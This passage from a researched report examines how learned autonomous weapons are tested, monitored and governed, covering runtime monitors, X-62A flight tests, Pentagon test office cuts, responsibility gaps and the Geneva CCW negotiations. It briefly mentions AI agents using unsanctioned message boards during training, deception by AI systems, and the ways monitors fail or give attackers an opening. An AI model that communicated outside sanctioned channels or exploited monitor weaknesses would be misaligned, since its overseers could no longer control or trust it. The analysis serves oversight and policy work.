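A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can specify using things the machine can measure, such as height, speed and distance. A drone could fly at a safe height, inside its assigned area, and still fire at a bus it had mistaken for a troop carrier. To prevent this, the monitor would have to recognise buses more reliably than the drone does, and if engineers could build and verify such a recogniser, they would have put it in the drone. A monitor can still block firing outside a certain area or without a pilot's permission, which reduces the number of possible mistakes but does not check the choice of target.

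Even the limits on flight can fail if the information behind them is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model. The monitor also relies on position data, which jamming can corrupt.

Some situations have no safe fallback. Levelling an aircraft's wings is a good way to avoid the ground, but it may be a very poor defence against a missile. A cyber agent may have no equivalent fallback, since stopping halfway through a change to a network can leave it broken.

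The Department of Defense guidebook describes a more ambitious monitor, which assesses whether the learned model is dependable for the current input. It might check whether the situation was rare in training, or whether a slight change in the input would alter the output. This could help with target recognition, but such assessments are much less certain than an altimeter reading. Testers have to show that the monitor detects problems in time, that control passes smoothly in both directions and that the fallback can do the job. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to consider whether that person will be tired or looking elsewhere. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor introduces more parts that can fail and gives hackers more to attack, so engineers should not use one where a simple controller would do.

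### Learned agents in a real F-16

The AlphaDogfight Trials, which a learned program won in 2020, were preparation for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger DARPA programme that aimed to build trust in autonomous air combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that ACE began with dogfights because human pilots have to master those basic manoeuvres before they move on to missions such as escorting other aircraft.

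Machine-learning agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, making 12 test flights in about two weeks, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) notes that the programme had gone from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit, ready to take over. ADBR reported that the team had no major problems but found some differences between the live flights and the simulations.

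By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights under the programme, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and that month it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to flying nose to nose, coming within about 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA describes these as the first dogfights in the air between an F-16 under AI control and one with a human pilot. The dogfights continued in 2024. The agency said that the safety pilots never had to take over during them, but officials would not say who won.

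Engineers kept rewriting the software between flights, changing over 100,000 lines of flight-critical code across the 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. If one unchanged program had made all 21 flights without a failure, testers could have ruled out failure rates above about 13 percent per flight. They cannot rule out even those rates for the final version, because it made only some of the flights. The programme did show that a team can revise learned software at this pace and keep flying it in a crewed aircraft. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat on 2 May 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. His flight showed great confidence in the aircraft but added almost nothing to the statistical evidence.

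ACE researchers also tried to measure pilots' trust during flight, when pilots could not stop to fill in a questionnaire. They tracked pilots' eyes and recorded how well they did other tasks while software flew the aircraft. A pilot who keeps checking the software probably does not trust it enough to focus on her own work, while one who never checks may trust it too much. Pilots' behavior is worth measuring as well as their stated trust. In a simulated flying task with 17 military aviators, the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found that stated trust was not enough to predict how much they used the automation.

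Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during real aerial manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. But the autonomous agents only appeared to be in control of the aircraft. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about pilots' attention but much weaker evidence about whether they can tell a trustworthy learned agent from an untrustworthy one.

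### The X-62A in 2026

The ACE flights left out much of what makes real combat difficult. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they did not include real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or any mission other than fighting other aircraft.

Newer tests have begun to add real sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how, in April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, counted 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Even if no attempt failed, 27 intercepts would rule out only failure rates above about 11 percent. Kohler's account mentions no jamming or attempts to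 fool the sensor, so these items, the hardest on the list, still need to be tested.

A separate Lockheed Martin agent learned in simulation to evade missiles and then flew more than 100 test points on the X-62A. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* reports that the agent's behaviour carried over consistently to the real aircraft. This is encouraging because agents often learn tricks that work only in a simulator.

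The April tests also included an agent from an outside supplier and better safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. The X-62A is due to receive a new radar next. Two other programmes build on ACE. DARPA's AI Reinforcements will study air combat with several agents that have incomplete information, and the U.S. Air Force's VENOM tests autonomy in conditions closer to those of operational units.

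### Advice for the Pentagon's testers

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the U.S. Air Force mostly tested AI with ad hoc procedures that varied by project. The committee concluded that the service could not successfully bring AI into its systems unless its testing improved significantly. It called for a general or senior civilian to lead this work with authority across the whole service, and repeated a US commission's call for a new approach to test, evaluation, verification and validation.

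The National Academies committee also questioned the usual sequence of tests. Developmental testing helps engineers while they work on a design, and operational testing then shows how the finished product performs in realistic use. Because a system that keeps changing is never finished, the committee recommended testing throughout a system's life, with instruments on fielded systems to track how their performance changes.

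The Department of Defense guidebook focuses more on what testers should do than on who should be in charge. It advises them to get involved early, examine the training data as well as the model, and find out what the developers are rewarding. A human-machine team may get a good result for bad reasons, so testers should also look at what the person and the machine each know, how they hand over control and where their attention goes. The guidebook notes that measures for this are incomplete, and it leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, and emerging issues with generative AI, to later editions. Dogfighting programs and language-model agents rely on those methods, so the guidance is thin for some of the least predictable systems.

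*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, focuses on what companies, testers and operators tell one another. It recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not face "hidden AI". It also suggests adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures put fewer lives at risk. This could substantially improve the statistics, because testers who can accept losing a few drones can run more trials and push the drones until they fail.

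CNAS also points out that novel tactics may improve a learned system's performance but hinder its adoption. For example, testers have no approved standard for judging the forbidden head-on attacks from the AlphaDogfight Trials, and a pilot may refuse to fly alongside a system that uses them. CNAS recommends that developers make a system's behaviour explainable to operators early on. Taken too far, this could lead developers to remove every tactic that surprises a tester, leaving the air force with a learned pilot that flies much like the pilots it already has. CNAS also recommends placing operators with developers early, which looks like the better safeguard because operators could help, while the system is still easy to change, to separate useful surprises from simulator tricks.

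### Cuts to the operational test office

On 28 May 2025, three months after the office for developmental testing published the guidebook, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the separate office that oversees operational testing of American weapons. The order reduced that office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended most of its contract support, which had involved another 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

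Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, beyond what the law required, that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the expected saving at more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million a year, according to CBS News, so the saving would be about four-fifths of its budget. The salaries of 48 government staff could account for only a small part of the saving, so most of it must come from contracts.

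The speed of updates matters for learning systems. If an enemy finds a pattern that blinds a drone, each week of review before the update leaves the drone vulnerable for another week. But each update also makes earlier test results less informative, so a force that updates faster needs to test more.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of independence. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted that the testing office exists because of concerns that the armed services were not testing their own weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that faulty weapons would eventually waste far more money than the cuts saved. In October, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk,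 according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

The savings and the predicted losses are both hard to check, because a fault that testers missed may not show up for years. The change in workload is clearer. The office was evaluating more than 230 weapons systems, according to CBS News. Before the order, it had roughly one person per system, counting contractors. With 46 people and the same list, each person would have to cover about five.

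## Responsibility and international law for unforeseen effects

Suppose a drone passes all its tests and then attacks an ambulance, killing people, because of something it learned that no test revealed. The developers never wanted it to do that, and the commander who launched it had no reason to expect it, so they and the testers can all honestly claim to have done their jobs.

### The responsibility gap

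The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that in cases like this there may be nobody to hold responsible. The argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it.
2. They have control over it only if they can foresee what it will do.
3. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot foresee what it will do.

If all three are true, neither the makers nor the users are responsible for what the machine does. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought society would have to accept it or stop using such machines.

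Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers can reply that they built a machine to make its own choices and warned that some would be bad. The commander can reply that she did not choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. (Sparrow also compared them to child soldiers, the comparison that Wood rejects in favour of dogs.)

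### Foresight, control and risk

Makers and users can usually foresee a good deal. With enough test flights, a drone's developers can estimate how often it will fail in similar conditions, though not when. Its operators also decide much of what it attacks. Sari (2026) argues that target selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates over several stages, so even a genuinely autonomous system does not do all the selecting.

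People also lose the excuse of ignorance once a behaviour has been observed. OpenAI's agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who runs similar agents now can hardly call that behaviour unforeseeable. People cannot foresee the first failure of a new kind, and the ambulance case is an example.

Control may not require foreseeing the exact failure. A soldier who fires through a closed door does not know who is behind it, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt took a similar view of autonomous weapons in 2013. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz summarises it, the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for the results, including for whether they took enough precautions. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded street, knowing that she cannot predict what it will do, can be held responsible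 for that choice.

Sparrow had anticipated this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as machines made more of the decisions. But fairness seems to depend more on what the commander knew. If her staff told her that the drone misidentifies one vehicle in 20, she accepted that risk, but if they told her only that it had passed extensive testing, she may not have known there was much risk to accept.

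The law gives her some protection in that second case. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, notes in an article for the Lieber Institute that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues to them are lawful when used within any limits the state has set. The commander therefore relies on the lawyers who reviewed the weapon, who rely on the testers, who rely partly on the company. Each may act reasonably on the information available. Knowledge can be so scattered across an organisation that nobody in it knows enough to be at fault, as happened before the Minab strike, when the correction to the school's listing was in the wrong database. An army can reduce this problem by deciding who must tell whom about a weapon's known failures, but it can do little about failures that nobody in the chain knows about.

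The premise that responsibility requires control is plausible for blame but much less so for compensation. In many legal systems, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation for violations. A state might therefore owe compensation for the attack on the ambulance even if no individual soldier deserves punishment.

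A state owes compensation only if somebody has broken the law, and an attack that results from a reasonable mistake may be lawful. The families of the dead could then get nothing, even if the state knew that it was using a weapon nobody fully understood. A rule that made states pay for any harm their autonomous weapons do to civilians would cover these cases without requiring proof that anyone was at fault.

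### Proving a crime

Criminal punishment is harder to impose, because prosecutors usually have to prove what somebody intended or knew. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted the second alternative as requiring virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

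Suppose an army flies 200 missions with a drone that has a 2 percent chance of attacking civilians on each one. The chance that at least one mission goes wrong is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so the general who approves all 200 can be almost certain that the drone will attack civilians at some point. The officer who launches any one drone takes a risk of only 2 percent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, which gives the officer a strong defence. The general can reply that every long bombing campaign kills some civilians by mistake, and that courts do not treat this as intending to kill them.

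Other courts have accepted less than certainty. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, though not negligently. Under that standard, a commander who knew that a drone often attacked civilians and used it among them anyway could be guilty. A commander who never asked how often it did so might be only negligent, which gives commanders an incentive not to ask.

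Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, including crimes they should have known about. That rule is of little help here because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

Evidence is also a problem. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming cuts a drone's link, people can be liable only for what they did before launch, and that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted. The Zaporizhzhia strike fits that description. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

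### What the laws of war require

Most of the relevant law applies before an attack, when people can still prevent harm. The rule of distinction protects civilians by requiring attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Related rules protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Additional Protocol I also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

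The proportionality rule forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Courts judge the attack by what a commander could reasonably have expected at the time, not by how it turned out. A commander who uses a learning system may have no firm expectation for a court to judge.

Suppose a drone is meant to destroy a missile launcher but would kill 20 people if it attacked a passing bus instead. If the chance of that mistake is 1 percent, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.2. If it is 8 percent, the number is 1.6. She might accept the lower figure and refuse the higher one, but 30 trials without an error would not tell her which is right, because a drone with an 8 percent error rate would get through them about one time in 12. (Some lawyers would treat attacking the bus as a failure of distinction rather than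 as incidental harm, but she needs the number either way.)

Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if they learn that the target is not military. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone without a communications link once it has launched, so verifying the target and choosing the means beforehand matter more.

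Sari breaks the duty to verify a target into four elements, beginning with gathering information, and argues that the division of labour between the operator and the system is what matters. For example, an operator might confirm from recent photographs that a road carries only military traffic, and leave the drone to pick out vehicles. The more of the recognition she leaves to the machine, the more verification means finding out how well it recognises things in that place. A commander who sends a drone into a blizzard without ever asking about its record in snow has probably not done everything feasible to verify the target.

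### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers normally consider the circumstances in which the armed forces intend to use it. Boothby notes that they need not consider others, but that the armed forces need new legal advice if the intended use changes. If lawyers reviewed a drone for tank battles in the desert, the armed forces therefore need new advice before using it against vehicles in a city, even if its model and other software have not changed.

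Software changes are harder to review. In December 2025 a draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons proposed reviewing any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. That is sensible for a new warhead, but with a learned model nobody knows whether a change is significant until they test the new version, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Testers would therefore have to check every update and send it to the lawyers if the results changed.

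Checking every update could be a lot of work. If each of the six companies competing to supply software for the US Air Force's new combat drones released one update a month, testers would have to check 72 versions a year for that programme alone.

Continued learning makes the problem worse, because the software changes without anyone releasing a new version. Thurnher, writing about autonomous targeting, considered the true breakthrough of systems like Google's self-driving car to be their ability to adapt and learn from their mistakes. In a weapon, this ability means the system in the field gradually becomes different from the one the lawyers approved. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a system to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates, so a drone that adjusted itself on every flight would need retesting after each one.

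A reviewer could instead approve limits on what the drone may learn. The drone might adapt how it flies in strong wind, with a verified monitor keeping it in its assigned area, while the part that recognises targets stays frozen. If engineers can separate the two, changes to how it flies probably do not need a new review each time. Changes to which objects it identifies as targets do need one, because the drone may then attack things that the lawyers' approval did not cover.

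Reviewers also have to decide which equipment counts as part of the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, describes networks in which one sensor spots a possible target, a program elsewhere analyses the data and a third machine fires, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. A network with 20 sensors, five analysis programs and four types of weapon can form 400 different chains. The expert group's final definition covers any combination of parts that can do the job together. Sari warns that equipment that is not a weapon might therefore need a legal review merely because its data could feed an autonomous weapon.

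Governments are still working out how to conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapon systems. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting Australia has convened on the subject.

### Outputs that nobody can explain

In a June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby asks ten questions about military AI whose workings nobody can explain. The second is whether good test results can take the place of an explanation. A system may get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same reasoning in combat with disastrous results. Similarly, DARPA's robot learned to detect Marines who walked but missed those who somersaulted. Linking several such systems makes their combined behavior even harder to explain.

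People also make mistakes, and the pace of modern war probably makes them more likely to. Boothby accepts this but argues that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors, whereas nobody may be able to find out in time what went wrong inside an AI system. He slightly overstates how well human errors can be understood, since people often explain their own reasons poorly. His point about timing is stronger, because an army can relieve an officer of duty within the hour, while Anthropic was still revising its explanation of its worst incident two months after first giving one.

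Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests setting different thresholds for different uses. A system that fires weapons would need a high score, and one that decides whether to use nuclear weapons might need ten out of ten. But no number of successful trials can show that a system never fails, so testing could not justify a score of ten, and requiring one amounts to banning any system whose workings are unexplained.

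Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself, and to test for all of them. No one can complete such a list for a system that might behave in ways nobody specified. Testers can check for the known causes and search for new ones. They should also record what they did not examine, so that the commander does not take the absence of a warning to mean that they tested for a problem and found none.

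Thresholds and written limits would also help to decide who is responsible for a bad outcome. If a state approves a drone for open country and a commander uses it in a town, she cannot defend herself by citing the approval. If she stays within the limits and the drone still attacks an ambulance, attention should turn to the people who set those limits.

Even so, states are unlikely to wait for explanations. Boothby expects a country fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that seems likely to give it a significant advantage. Some autonomous weapons already contain elements that might be illegal under a strict reading of the law.

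### A ban or existing law

The ICRC argues that unpredictable autonomous weapons should be banned because people who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot properly apply the rules of distinction, proportionality or precautions. An attack with such a weapon therefore carries a serious risk of being indiscriminate, even if the commander has good intentions. With an explicit ban, states would not each have to work out how the general rules apply to these weapons.

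The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle without a significant risk that such weapons would attack civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and criminals would get hold of them.

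The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to carrying civilian passengers. A weapon launched with correct information about the bus might still kill civilians an hour later. This restriction would remove some of the hardest judgements about context, but not the risk of misidentification.

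Russia and the United States hold that existing law is sufficient. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should decide the form of human control. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. The US government preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news service JURIST.

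If the law already forbids weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit, a ban on unpredictable weapons may add little beyond new terms to dispute. But existing law does not specify how much evidence a state needs before it can claim to have anticipated a weapon's effects. Governments review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. Two governments could agree on every general principle while one fielded a drone after 30 trials and the other required 3,000. Some states, including the United States, have not joined Additional Protocol I, although the basic duties of distinction and proportionality still bind them. More detailed rules would help if they specified what counts as enough evidence.

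### What the Geneva group wrote

States have negotiated these questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible agreement.

The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December 2025, prohibited using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The ban applied to certain uses rather than to a type of machine, so the same drone might be permitted over empty farmland and prohibited in a city. The wording requires attackers to both anticipate and limit the effects, so it is not enough to know that a weapon will kill many civilians, or to keep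 it in a small area without knowing what it will do there.

Another clause called on states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone from learning to search a wider area or to stay out longer. It would be less effective against changes in how the drone classifies objects. If a drone ordered to attack tanks gradually learned to classify tractors as tanks, it would attack tractors even though its orders had not changed. The clause also does nothing about unspecified behaviour in a frozen model, because that behaviour was there before the mission began.

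The GGE on LAWS ruled out Matthias's conclusion. Its draft text declared that states and individuals remain responsible at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That is a good principle for a court to start from, but it does not identify who should answer for the ambulance. The draft also called for understandable controls, training on what a weapon can and cannot do, and investigations of incidents that may have broken the law.

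The December text contained no duty to make weapons predictable or explainable, but by July 2026 the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC regarded this requirement as the companion to the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation also noted that each word has its own technical meaning in engineering. The delegation would have accepted systems that were "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable to inform human judgement.

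No weapon is perfectly predictable, so the draft needed a qualifier such as "adequately", even though the word sounds like a loophole. States would still have decided what counted as adequate, but the draft would have been valuable because it would have obliged them to decide and to have some evidence for their answer.

### What survived the last night

The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a compromise that Thursday, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States had disagreed over whether it should use "shall", which sounded like a treaty, or "should", which might weaken duties they already had. He kept the disputed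 terms on predictability but added clarifications.

The chair also made a smaller change that matters for learning systems. An earlier version would have required states to ensure that people understood a weapon. He thought this too difficult to guarantee, so the new version required only that people could understand it. A weapon might meet that standard if an engineer at the factory could explain it, even though the officer launching it could not.

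Switzerland called the result the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against deleting anything more. Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable". The next day, American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for about 15 hours, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" systems, a duty to consider ethics, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that civil society observers had left the room and the UN's cameras were off. The two countries each had about ten lawyers there, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

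The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Neither government answered its questions. Austria's public statement a week later supports part of the story. Its delegate regretted that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but did not name the countries.

Paragraph 32 of the July draft banned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and that ban probably survived. According to a United Nations transcript from the last afternoon, Türkiye's delegate named paragraph 32 among those that used the word "must", and the Post's list of deletions does not include the ban. Türkiye also put on record that such paragraphs only reflect obligations a state already has, which would mean the ban adds nothing to the law.

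The clause on mission parameters also seems to have remained in some form. In the same statement, Türkiye insisted that it did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorised. Self-protection could be a large exception if the drone's own system determines what counts as a threat. Türkiye did not mention real-time machine learning, so it is less clear whether the reference to it remained.

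| Clause | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Duty of predictability and reliability | No | Yes | Deleted |
| Limit on systems changing their own mission parameters | Yes | Probably | Probably, in some form |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | Deleted |
| Restraint on making or transferring unlawful weapons | Yes | Yes | Deleted |

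The group probably dropped explainability too. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the adopted report a week later, his summary mentioned only that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. On this point the group ended up close to its December text, which had called for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations.

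After years of discussion, the group agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, based on what a weapon can do rather than what its designers intended. The chair explained on the last day that an operator who picks a particular enemy formation has chosen the targets herself. If she picks only a category, such as tanks, and the machine decides which ones to attack, it counts as an autonomous weapon. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

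### The November review conference

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start those negotiations. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

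The consensus rule gave that majority little power. Over the last two days, the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, then a protocol again, and finally "an instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still said states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

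Løvold, who wanted a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The JURIST account also quotes the ICRC as regretting that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that tired negotiators thought the deal was better than nothing.

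The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. It could restore the duty of predictability, or turn the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate into a rule specifying what evidence a state needs. It will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, though any single state can still block a binding protocol.

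## What commissions, governments and researchers propose

The Geneva group has until the end of 2028 to write its instrument. Until then, armed forces work under rules that their own governments make. The most detailed proposals for those rules came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 and which published its final report in March 2021. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted the American military to adopt AI much faster and saw unpredictable machines as one obstacle.

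### Justified confidence

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* predicts that leaders will not adopt machines, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them if they are unpredictable in ways that do serious damage. The commission therefore wanted agencies to have "justified confidence" in a system before fielding it. The term comes from an engineering standard, under which people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. Justified confidence requires evidence that other people can inspect, whereas an operator can have calibrated trust without being able to defend it to anyone.

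The commission left open how much confidence is enough, because that depends on the circumstances. But its principle has consequences for testing. Suppose an army will accept an expected loss of *L* each time it uses a system, and one failure would cost *H*. The failure rate then has to be below *L*/*H*. Ruling out a failure rate above *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, so testers need about

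3 × *H* ÷ *L*

clean trials. If *L* is 1, a scouting drone whose failure would cost 100 needs 300 trials. An armed version whose failure would cost 10,000 needs 30,000, even if the two run the same software. Officers will disagree about *H* and *L*, but they will at least have to say what they are assuming.

A footnote in the commission's chapter suggests a more practical measure, which is for developers to label each system with the narrow task and mission for which they designed and tested it, and with requirements for retesting and retraining if someone uses it elsewhere. This would help when a machine with a good record in one place moves to another. A commander could see from the label that nobody had tested the machine for the new place, though not how it would behave there.

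### Continuous testing and shared records

The commission judged that older testing methods could not show that AI would perform as intended, particularly alongside people and other systems. It called for "an entirely new type of TEVV" (test, evaluation, verification and validation), with continuous testing, better test ranges, and standard measures from NIST, the US standards agency. It also wanted engineers to build systems whose parts check the data they receive and pass on, with a monitor to detect anomalies. Instruments that record how a system runs would also help investigators and auditors. The commission acknowledged that monitors and sensors can give spies and hackers another way in.

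The Pentagon has adopted some of these proposals, including a guidebook for AI testers in 2025, but three months later it ordered the staff of its operational test office cut by about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, says the Pentagon's weapons testers play a reactive role. It recommends practices from product development that would involve them earlier.

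In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the operational test office to ensure that such weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would probably make the requirement very hard to meet.

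The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, a modest proposal that suits learning systems unusually well. Suppose an air force has 200 drones running the same frozen model, in units of ten, and each drone flies ten missions a month. If a fault appears once in 1,000 missions, each unit will see it about once every ten months and probably dismiss it as a fluke, but it will appear about twice a month across the whole force. Analysts with a shared record could notice the pattern within a few months if crews recognise the fault and report it, though drones that fly without a link may leave them nothing to report.

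Republicans on the committee accepted these provisions, which largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats. That is some evidence that the provisions could outlast a change of government, but they were not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text on 8 December that draws on both its own bill and the one the House passed in July, and negotiators reconciling two bills often drop or weaken provisions that only one chamber wrote.

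### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Besides its general call for human judgement, the 2023 text requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review they check, among other things, that operators understand the machine's limitations under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and its use.

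Several of the Department of Defense's testing rules suit learning systems. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is close to what this field calls unspecified behaviour. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. The department thus accepts that testing will miss some faults. Quick reprogramming works well for a coding error but less well for a learned fault, because retraining may only make the fault rarer.

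After a weapon enters service, any change to it needs appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. The directive describes part of this testing in terms borrowed from ordinary software. Testers identify new "operating states", and may have to repeat the whole operational test if the table of possible moves between states changes. For a simple drone with four states (patrolling, tracking, attacking and returning), the table would have 4 × 4 = 16 entries, each recording whether the drone can go from one state to another.

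If an update makes the drone mistake tractors for tanks, it still goes from patrolling to tracking to attacking, so all 16 entries stay the same. A tester who compared only the tables would find nothing wrong. The directive also tells testers to identify "other relevant changes", and those testing a trained model must rely mainly on this instruction to catch such errors.

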